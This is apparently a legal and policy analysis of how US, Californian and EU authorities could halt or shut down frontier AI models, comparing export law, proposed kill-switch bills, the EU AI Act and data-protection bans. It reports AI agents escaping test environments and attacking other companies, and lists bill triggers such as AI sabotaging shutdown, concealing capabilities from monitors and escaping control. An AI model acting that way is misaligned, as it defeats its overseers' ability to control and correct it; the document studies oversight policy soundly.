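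A company that needs a model back within days would ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant almost immediately. One issued without hearing the other side lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for good cause. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. For either, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show four things:

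- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order would serve the public interest.

When the government is the opponent, judges usually consider the last two factors together. Irreparable harm might be the easiest factor for a developer to prove. Lost sales normally don't qualify because a court can award money later, but the federal government is generally immune from paying such damages. National security would weigh heavily in the government's favour. In *Winter*, the justices gave great weight to the Navy's judgement that it needed to train with sonar, despite possible harm to whales.

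A developer could also bring constitutional claims, which the exemption in section 4821 does not mention. It could argue under the First Amendment that blocking a model's answers suppresses speech, or that the government singled the company out for its opinions. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away a person's property or liberty. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a company forced to sell wind farms near a naval site should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic said the June letter contained no details of the security concern, so this precedent would help it. The government would reply that Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners.

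Two rulings in a separate dispute show how unpredictable these cases can be. Anthropic sued the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk, a label that affects what the military buys, not what the public can use. In August a federal judge in California called the label unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the judge found the Pentagon was punishing the company for its public criticism during contract negotiations. But a divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Claude, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. A developer with strong evidence of a political motive can therefore win, though perhaps not in every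 court.

The developer could also apply for the licence. Under the procedures Congress adopted for section 4817, agencies have up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. In June, negotiation took much less than 90 days, and probably less time than a full court case would have taken.

### Sanctions, defence production and injunctions

Other federal and state powers could halt an AI model, but nobody has used them to shut down a frontier model. They differ in who can use them and what they can stop.

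| Power | Who acts | How fast | What it can stop | How long it lasts | Training in the US by US staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | On receipt | Exports, and releases to foreign persons | Until the department withdraws it | Mostly out of reach |
| Economic sanctions | President and Treasury | The same day, once the president has declared an emergency | Dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | While the emergency lasts, with yearly renewal | Only through a foreign interest |
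| Defense Production Act | President, usually through a department | On receipt | Uses of materials, services or facilities that conflict with defence needs | As the order states | Possibly, but untested |
| Federal Trade Commission injunction | The commission, then a federal judge | Days to months | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Usually until the commission's own case ends | Only if the training breaks the law |
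| State injunction | Attorney general, then a judge | Days to months | Violations of state law | Until trial or a further order | Only if the training breaks the law |

Sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president declare an emergency over a threat largely from abroad and then block certain dealings with foreigners. The Treasury already uses this law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it can claim authority over hosted services more easily than the Commerce Department can. Even so, sanctions are a weaker basis for the June order than export law, according to the Harvard essay. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, and an existing emergency order on information technology was meant to keep dangerous foreign products out of the United States rather than to stop American products from going abroad.

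The Berman Amendment further limits this emergency law by barring the president from using it to block "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Legion argued that Fable and its answers fall into that category. The argument has some force because most answers are text, but Congress wrote the list before computers could produce attack code on demand. The amendment also doesn't protect some material that export law already controls.

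Section 4817 bars the department from using that section to control technology described in the part of the emergency law that contains the amendment. The Harvard essay is therefore only partly right to present the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack. If a court agreed with Legion about Fable, Lutnick would lose one of his two grounds as well.

The Defense Production Act of 1950, better known as a way to make companies produce things, also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Under Commerce Department regulations, officials can issue a directive requiring a company to stop making an item or stop using a facility for a particular purpose. A data centre could plausibly count as a facility, and the law applies even if nothing leaves the country.

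The main difficulty is that the Act exists to move scarce resources towards defence, and officials would be using it to prevent a product from existing. They could argue that the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which a model skilled at hacking might threaten, but judges would probably want clearer permission from Congress for such a large step. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so the government would first have to check that they were still in force.

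A president can't simply order a halt without a suitable statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, even though a strike threatened production during the Korean War.

Injunctions are slower because officials have to persuade a judge before anything stops. The Federal Trade Commission can seek one when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking or about to break consumer-protection law. A practice is unfair under that law if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The commission could seek an injunction against a company that lied about its safeguards, for example, but a model's dangerous ability is not in itself a violation.

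State attorneys general have similar powers under their own states' laws, and a judge can punish a company for contempt if it disobeys a court order. An order from one state could affect a model everywhere, since a company may not be able to run a separate version for that state's residents. The company would then argue that the Constitution prevents one state from regulating business in the others.

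### Why export law rarely reaches training

An "is informed" letter cannot reach a model that American engineers train in Texas, on chips already there, if nobody outside the team has access to it. This is true however dangerous the model is, because nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives technology. The June letter's reference to "in-country" transfers does not change this, because the Act defines these as changes of use or user within a foreign country.

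Export law can still limit who works on a model. Giving weights or source code to engineers who are foreign nationals without permanent residence could be a deemed export, which the department could forbid. For its first two weeks, the June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. A similar order during a training run could slow the run badly if those employees were hard to replace, but the company could legally continue with the rest of its staff.

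Export controls apply more easily to training abroad. A US developer that moves weights to an overseas data centre is exporting them, and foreign companies often depend on American chips. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has also required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. According to Kasanmascheff, an operator can need a licence even for chips it already has if it starts using them for such a company.

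The Act contains one power over Americans that does not depend on an export. The president must control the activities of US persons relating to specific nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and to foreign military-intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended the regulations to some work for those services. An American company that trained a model for one of them could fall under these rules, but a general-purpose model that contains a lot of information about biology is not obviously related to any specific weapon.

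An injunction may be the most direct way to stop an ordinary domestic training run, because a court with power over the company can forbid conduct that takes place entirely within the country. The judge still needs a violation of law. The Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo-storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition, and in a 2021 settlement the company agreed to delete models it had developed with users' photos. The settlement came after the models had been trained and required the company's consent.

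Florida's pending request to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails would go further. Its attorney general would have to connect future training to a breach of Florida law, although the new models have not yet harmed anyone. Evidence about ChatGPT's effects on its present users may help him restrict ChatGPT, but it is much less informative about a model that OpenAI has not finished training.

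## Proposed US shutdown laws

Four proposals from the second half of 2026 would either give officials clearer power to stop an AI model or stop some AI development outright. None had become law by early December.

Two of the proposals are bipartisan bills introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is mostly about safety plans and outside audits, but its section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency.

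Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed on 23 September with S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, which would impose a halt directly. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency has rules in place. California's Government Operations Agency completed the fourth proposal, the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November.

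| | California report | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The law taking effect |
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Congress, then a new federal department |
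| Who and what is covered | Major developers of advanced models | Systems that used over $100 million of computing, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Advanced" AI development; superintelligence |
| Training | Yes, through shutdown plans | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Duration | Until the imminent danger passes | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Until the agency has rules; the ban is permanent |
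| Court review | Available at once, while the order stays in force | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Not in the sponsors' summary |
| Maximum penalty | Not in the governor's summary | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | Dissolution of the company; 20 years in prison |
| Status in December 2026 | Recommendations | Introduced in the House | Introduced in the House | Introduced in both chambers |

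### California's second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California shutdown bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. Before training one of the largest AI models, a developer would have had to build in a way to halt the training and shut the model down completely. According to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, the bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Officials could not have ordered a shutdown themselves, so the attorney general would have had to go to court. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

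Two years later, Newsom changed his mind about the kill switch. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he asked for advice on requiring one for frontier models and having an independent organisation continually check that it worked. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked other companies.

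The resulting report goes further than the bill he vetoed, because it proposes that state officials could issue a shutdown order. The developer would still have first responsibility for containing a failure. According to Al Bayan, the state would intervene only in exceptional cases, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, when the company could not or would not act, and a full shutdown would be the last resort. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist being turned off or copy parts of itself to other servers. UA.News reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and revise its safety guidance.

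Waiting until a company fails or refuses to fix a problem protects developers from hasty officials, but that failure or refusal may be hard to establish during a crisis. The White House and Anthropic still disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix Fable in June.

The state also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. A cap could restrict training before any emergency, so it may matter more to developers than the shutdown power.

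California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Al Bayan reports that Xavier Becerra, who was elected to succeed Newsom, intends to work with legislators to turn the recommendations into law.

### Acting on an incident or on a risk

Under Lieu's draft of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. A system would have to do at least one of the following:

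- sabotage or interfere with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- cause at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend
- conceal a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- escape control, which the draft defines as pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary could not act on evidence of danger alone. If a laboratory found that its model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon, the Secretary probably could not order anything until one of these incidents followed. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, describes a broader power than the draft does, covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

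The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before anything has gone wrong. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

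The word "imminent" is the weak point, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The risk must therefore exist now, but the harm need not be close. A model that might foreseeably help somebody build a weapon in three years arguably poses a present risk. A judge might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a Secretary who wanted to act early could cite the definition.

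The FRONTIER Act also disregards the risk from information if the public can already get a similar version from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. In June, Anthropic argued that rival models could find the same software flaws as Fable. That argument would carry less weight under this bill, although Anthropic could still say that such help was publicly available and so fell outside the definition's clause on weapons.

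California's "compelling evidence" standard of proof is stricter than the one either bill sets for a first order. If legislators keep that phrase, I expect lawyers in a real case to argue mainly about what it means.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) uses the breach as his main example of why the government needs a kill switch, but his own draft legislation may not cover it.

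The draft counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the attack happened while OpenAI was testing the models internally, so OpenAI could claim that it doesn't count.

The government would answer that the draft defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models were on the internet. This is a sensible reading of "red-teaming", but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft leaves undefined and which presumably does not have to take place in a controlled environment. On the wording alone, OpenAI has a slightly better case, though a judge might doubt that Congress meant to excuse a test that ended in a break-in at another company.

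The draft bill can also be read as either covering or excluding unreleased models. It applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If officials apply this test to each system, a model still in the laboratory is not covered. If they apply it to the company as a whole, OpenAI qualifies through ChatGPT, and its unreleased models could be covered too, because the definition of a covered system does not require that anyone outside the company has used it.

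These gaps are probably unintentional, since the draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its role later that month. Congress could close the larger gap by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the controlled environment, and the other by explicitly naming internal use.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers "development, deployment, or internal use" and has no exclusion for testing. To use it, the Secretary of Commerce would still have to connect the Hugging Face breach to a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, which is far beyond what the models did. California's alternative trigger, a serious risk of losing human control, fits the breach most easily.

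### Which proposals reach a training run

The Kill Switch Act lists actions against a model that is already working: stopping it from producing answers, cutting off users, suspending accounts and shutting the system down. An order "may include" these actions, so the Secretary might try to add a ban on further training. But the bill applies to systems "developed" with more than $100 million of computing, and a half-trained model may not yet count as such a system.

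The FRONTIER Act covers training because the word "development" includes it. It is somewhat unclear whether the Act covers the early part of a training run, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the bill also treats a company that has only started training such a model as a frontier developer, which suggests that the Secretary of Commerce could act before the run passes the threshold. A small change to the wording would remove the ambiguity.

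Section 8 covers evasion more carefully. An order against one model would also apply to modified versions of it and to later models trained in substantial part on its answers or weights, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning a suspended model and renaming it. The order would also bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer break it, which could include a cloud provider.

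The Sanders-Casar bill would stop training without an order to any particular company. Its sponsors' summary gives no threshold for "advanced" AI, and the choice would greatly affect which training runs the bill stops. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, would cover runs a tenth the size of those the FRONTIER Act covers. Casar also says the bill would immediately halt work on certain dangerous abilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate).

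The scope of the permanent ban is harder to limit. The summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably meet this definition. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the weights of a model it had shut down. Preservation is better for an emergency order because investigators may need the model and officials may have misjudged it.

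### Time limits and judges

The FRONTIER Act sets out the procedure in the most detail. The Secretary of Commerce could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A longer halt would need a written finding and a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

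Every order would have to state what would end it. The Secretary would have 14 days to decide on a developer's application to lift an order. Anthropic had neither protection in June, when the letter restricted its models "until further notice". The Securities and Exchange Commission's emergency power over financial markets is also time-limited.

Under the FRONTIER Act, however, no court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could ask for a hearing in the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, but the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose would also decide the result. A company could therefore be offline for 18 days, the full length of Anthropic's suspension, without a judge considering whether the evidence was adequate.

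Once an order is final, the federal district court in Washington could set the halt aside as arbitrary or unlawful. This would improve on export law, which exempts such decisions from the usual review on those grounds.

The Kill Switch Act would let a developer challenge a shutdown order in court sooner, but it sets no end date for the order. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The developer could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington. The draft doesn't require the Secretary to lift an order when the danger has passed.

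Unlike Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, it would require the company to confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or other forensic work.

California's report comes closest to a sensible balance between speed and review, because a developer could seek a temporary injunction as soon as an emergency order took effect. Adding the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates would make it harder for officials to leave the order in place just because nobody wanted to be responsible for lifting it.

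### What a fine of $20 million a day would do

The Kill Switch Act would allow a civil penalty of up to $20 million for each day that a company disobeyed a shutdown order. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. That comes to about $178 million a day:

$65 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $178 million

$20 million ÷ $178 million ≈ 11%

If a company of that size defied an order for 18 days, the fine could reach $360 million, while its revenue over the same period would be about $3.2 billion. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty of $10 million a day would be half as large, or under 6% of revenue.

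Whether the company would gain by disobeying depends on its profit from the model that officials want stopped, which these percentages don't show. Suppose the model brings in half of the company's revenue, or $89 million a day, and costs half of that to run. Keeping it on would earn the company roughly $45 million a day before the fine and $25 million after it. If the model brings in only a tenth of the company's revenue, the maximum fine is larger than all the revenue from the model.

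A fixed maximum fine also burdens smaller companies more than larger ones. The smallest developer covered by the bill takes in $500 million a year from its AI system, or about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times that daily amount. A maximum set as a share of revenue would deter large and small companies more evenly.

The Secretary could also refer a company that disobeyed to the attorney general, who could ask a judge for an injunction. A company that ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court. Cloud providers and large customers would probably not want to stay involved for long. However, $20 million is the maximum fine, and the department would have to hold a hearing before imposing any fine.

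A developer ordered to halt a training run would compare the fine with the value of finishing before its competitors. Its revenue is almost no guide to whether the fine would deter it, because an unfinished model earns nothing. At $20 million a day, defying the order for a month would cost $600 million. A company that expected a lead of a few months to be worth billions might choose to pay.

Criminal liability gives executives more reason to comply, because a company can pay a fine but cannot serve a prison sentence for its chief executive. The FRONTIER Act provides for up to 10 years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order or directs someone else to. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty, unlike the export law behind the June letter. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, individuals would risk 20 years in prison and companies would risk what the sponsors call the "corporate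 death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

Prosecutors would have to prove wilfulness beyond reasonable doubt, so the threat of prosecution works best when an order is precise. A vague order might frighten managers into stopping far more than the government asked. The Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence carries that risk because researchers could struggle to tell whether a new model qualifies.

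### The arguments over an emergency power

The best argument for a new law is that existing laws were made for other purposes. Export controls, for example, mostly cannot stop American engineers from training a model in the United States. Lieu also stresses urgency, pointing out in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that advanced models were already carrying out unauthorised hacks on other companies.

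Supporters doubt that developers will stop by themselves. Sanders's office said that companies had promised to pause if their safeguards fell behind, but that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Anthropic later delayed training, which weakens this complaint a little, but the company can end the delay whenever it likes. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the supporters of the Sanders-Casar bill.

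The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements to compulsory approval. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Executive Order 14409, issued in June, set up a process for developers to voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release. Trump has cited competition from China and called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to Jefferson Public Radio.

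The competition argument is strongest against the Sanders-Casar pause, which would stop every American developer of advanced AI until Congress and a new department wrote the rules. That could take years. The sponsors want international agreements and export controls to hold back foreign developers, but those would also take time, and other governments might refuse. An order against one dangerous model would harm the country much less, because the developer's competitors could keep working and the halted company would bear most of the loss.

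Opponents can also cite the June halt as evidence that officials might use a shutdown power arbitrarily. The government gave Anthropic few details and had been quarrelling with the company for months. I think this is a better argument for a careful statute than for no statute, because officials imposed the halt without a dedicated power, using a law with no fixed end date and very limited court review.

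The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent a repeat by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could probably get around this by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter was based on the danger that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models, which a future Secretary could describe as an ordinary export problem. The bill covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so a developer would have to persuade a judge that such risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

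A shutdown power could also make companies more secretive. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to report a covered incident within 15 days, and the same incident could lead to an order against the developer. California's approach relies less on self-reporting and gives independent auditors access to the models. But Jefferson Public Radio reported that Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The state is therefore considering whether officials should assign the auditors.

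Federal law might undo that part of California's plan. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan, names California's existing safety law as one of the bill's targets. The barred requirements do not include emergency shutdowns, so California might keep the power to turn a model off but lose much of its independent means of finding out when it should.

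## Emergency orders by European and other regulators

The European Union already has the kind of shutdown power that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to restrict or recall a general-purpose AI model, though by early December it did not appear to have done so. The halts that regulators outside the United States have obtained are based on older laws about personal data and online content.

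### From an alert to a recall

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers have extra duties if their models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office.

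*Article 90* of the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An alert allows the Commission to start using its powers once it has informed a board of member state representatives, but does not stop anything by itself.

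The Commission can then ask the provider for documents and set a deadline under *Article 91*. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting the board. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and lets officials demand the weights, the source code and any access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logging so that it cannot monitor the tests.

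The power to halt a model is in *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

- comply with its documentation, copyright and representation duties
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about one
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Withdrawal stops further supply of a product, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, and even a recall could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model.

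*The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a provider can be fined for ignoring a "request". *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days of sales. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, that would equal about 55 days of EU sales, or fewer if the company had grown since the previous year. The article mentions "periodic penalty payments", which would build up for as long as a company disobeyed, but it expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines.

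The Commission also cannot enter a data centre and switch off a server on its own. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that coercive measures inside a member state still involve national authorities. Those authorities have their own powers over AI systems, meaning finished products, not the models inside them. They can provisionally ban a dangerous product from their national market if the company fails to correct it in time.

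### How fast the Commission could act

A case that went through every stage would probably take months, but the Act does not require every stage. Under Article 93, only a request to reduce a systemic risk requires a prior evaluation. The AI Office can choose whether to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making any request.

Article 94 of the Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product supervision, including at least 10 working days to comment before an authority acts. In an ordinary case, the Commission could therefore impose a restriction about two weeks after telling the provider what it intended, if officials already had their evidence. In an urgent case, an authority can skip the comment period.

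The quickest route is an interim measure. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Officials need only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence appears to show an infringement before a full investigation. The rule took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It sets no minimum notice, so an order could in principle follow within a day. A separate guarantee of at least 21 days for written comments applies only before a fine.

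The interim power is limited because it requires an apparent breach of the Act, and a dangerous ability is not in itself a breach. In a case like that of Fable 5, officials would have to argue that the provider had inadequately assessed or reduced the risk, not just that someone had found a jailbreak. This would be especially difficult for models released before August 2025 because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

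The other weakness is the power's legal basis. The AI Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, but does not expressly authorise it to create interim bans in those arrangements. A provider could argue that only the EU's legislators can grant such a power. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only provides a faster procedure. The provider could take the question to the EU's courts, but the ban would stay in force during the case unless a judge suspended it.

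Staffing may slow the Commission more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Officials can act on a company's admission of a serious incident, but if they have to discover the danger by testing a frontier model, a team of that size will make little progress in a weekend.

### Use of the power since August

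The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

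When a reporter asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

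Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". The Commission was therefore still gathering information more than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. This is weak evidence about how it would handle an emergency, because both companies had already dealt with the immediate danger and officials were looking into past conduct.

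Three research and advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, want the Commission to go further. Their open letter, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged it to use all its powers, up to removal from the market. Any such order would also become part of a trade dispute, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

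### Models that are still in training

The EU AI Act gives no clear power to stop a training run. Article 93 concerns a model's availability on the market, and an unfinished model is not on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before release.

However, some duties begin well before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which it may know before training ends. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". Providers must also assess systemic risks from a model's development. The Commission can therefore learn about a run in progress and ask about its safety,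 though its power to order the provider to stop is unclear.

Officials might try to turn those duties into a halt. If an evaluation raised serious concern, they could request measures to reduce the risk and argue that only suspending training would be adequate. They could also use the interim power, since the regulation lists keeping a model off the market only as an example of an interim measure. But they would be extending rules about the sale of models to cover training, and a judge might well object.

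The argument is stronger if the company has already released the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's later development work belongs to the same lifecycle, so an order could more easily cover further reinforcement learning on a released model than a new pretraining run. Even this argument depends on the guidelines, which the EU's Court of Justice does not have to follow.

Models that a developer uses only in-house may also escape the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments for and against applying the Act to these models, which researchers commonly suspect are developers' most capable ones. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as being on the market if the provider uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A laboratory might meet that test if it relied on an unreleased model to write the code for its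 public chatbot, but would not if it were only training the model.

The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may settle part of this. According to Bloomberg's sources, the summer's incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission argued this successfully in court, it would have a firmer basis for intervening before release, but it would still have no express power to stop the computation.

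### Bans on processing personal data

National data-protection authorities have moved much faster than the AI Office. Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" of personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Processing includes collecting the data, storing it and training a model on it. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

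A national authority cannot always act alone, because the authority in the member state where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. Many American technology firms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of these cases.

Article 66 makes an exception for urgent cases, in which another authority can impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for an urgent binding decision within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, used the procedure in 2023 to stop Meta from targeting advertisements at Norwegians based on their behaviour. Its order took effect in August, and in late October the board told the Irish authority to ban the practice across the European Economic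 Area.

When Italy acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI had no European headquarters, so the Italian authority did not need Article 66. OpenAI moved responsibility for its European users to an Irish company in February 2024, so a similar Italian order today would probably last no more than three months without support from the Irish authority or the board.

### Seven interventions between 2023 and 2026

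Regulators obtained the following halts under data-protection or online-content law. Two of them, in Ireland and South Korea, were agreements made under legal pressure, not orders.

| Case | Legal basis | Time to the stop | What stopped | How the authority checked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | GDPR Article 58(2)(f) | About a day | Access from Italy | OpenAI's reports; the block was visible | After 28 days, with new notices, opt-outs and an age check |
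| Brazil, Meta, July 2024 | Data-protection and administrative law | Immediate on paper | Use of personal data to train generative AI | Documents and a signed declaration | After 59 days, under a compliance plan |
| Ireland, X, August 2024 | Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Days after the court application | Use of certain EU posts to train Grok | X's undertaking to the court | None; the undertaking became permanent |
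| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | GDPR Article 58(2)(f) | App left the stores a day before the order | New downloads; the order covered all Italian users' data | App stores were visible; data use in China was not | No end date in the order |
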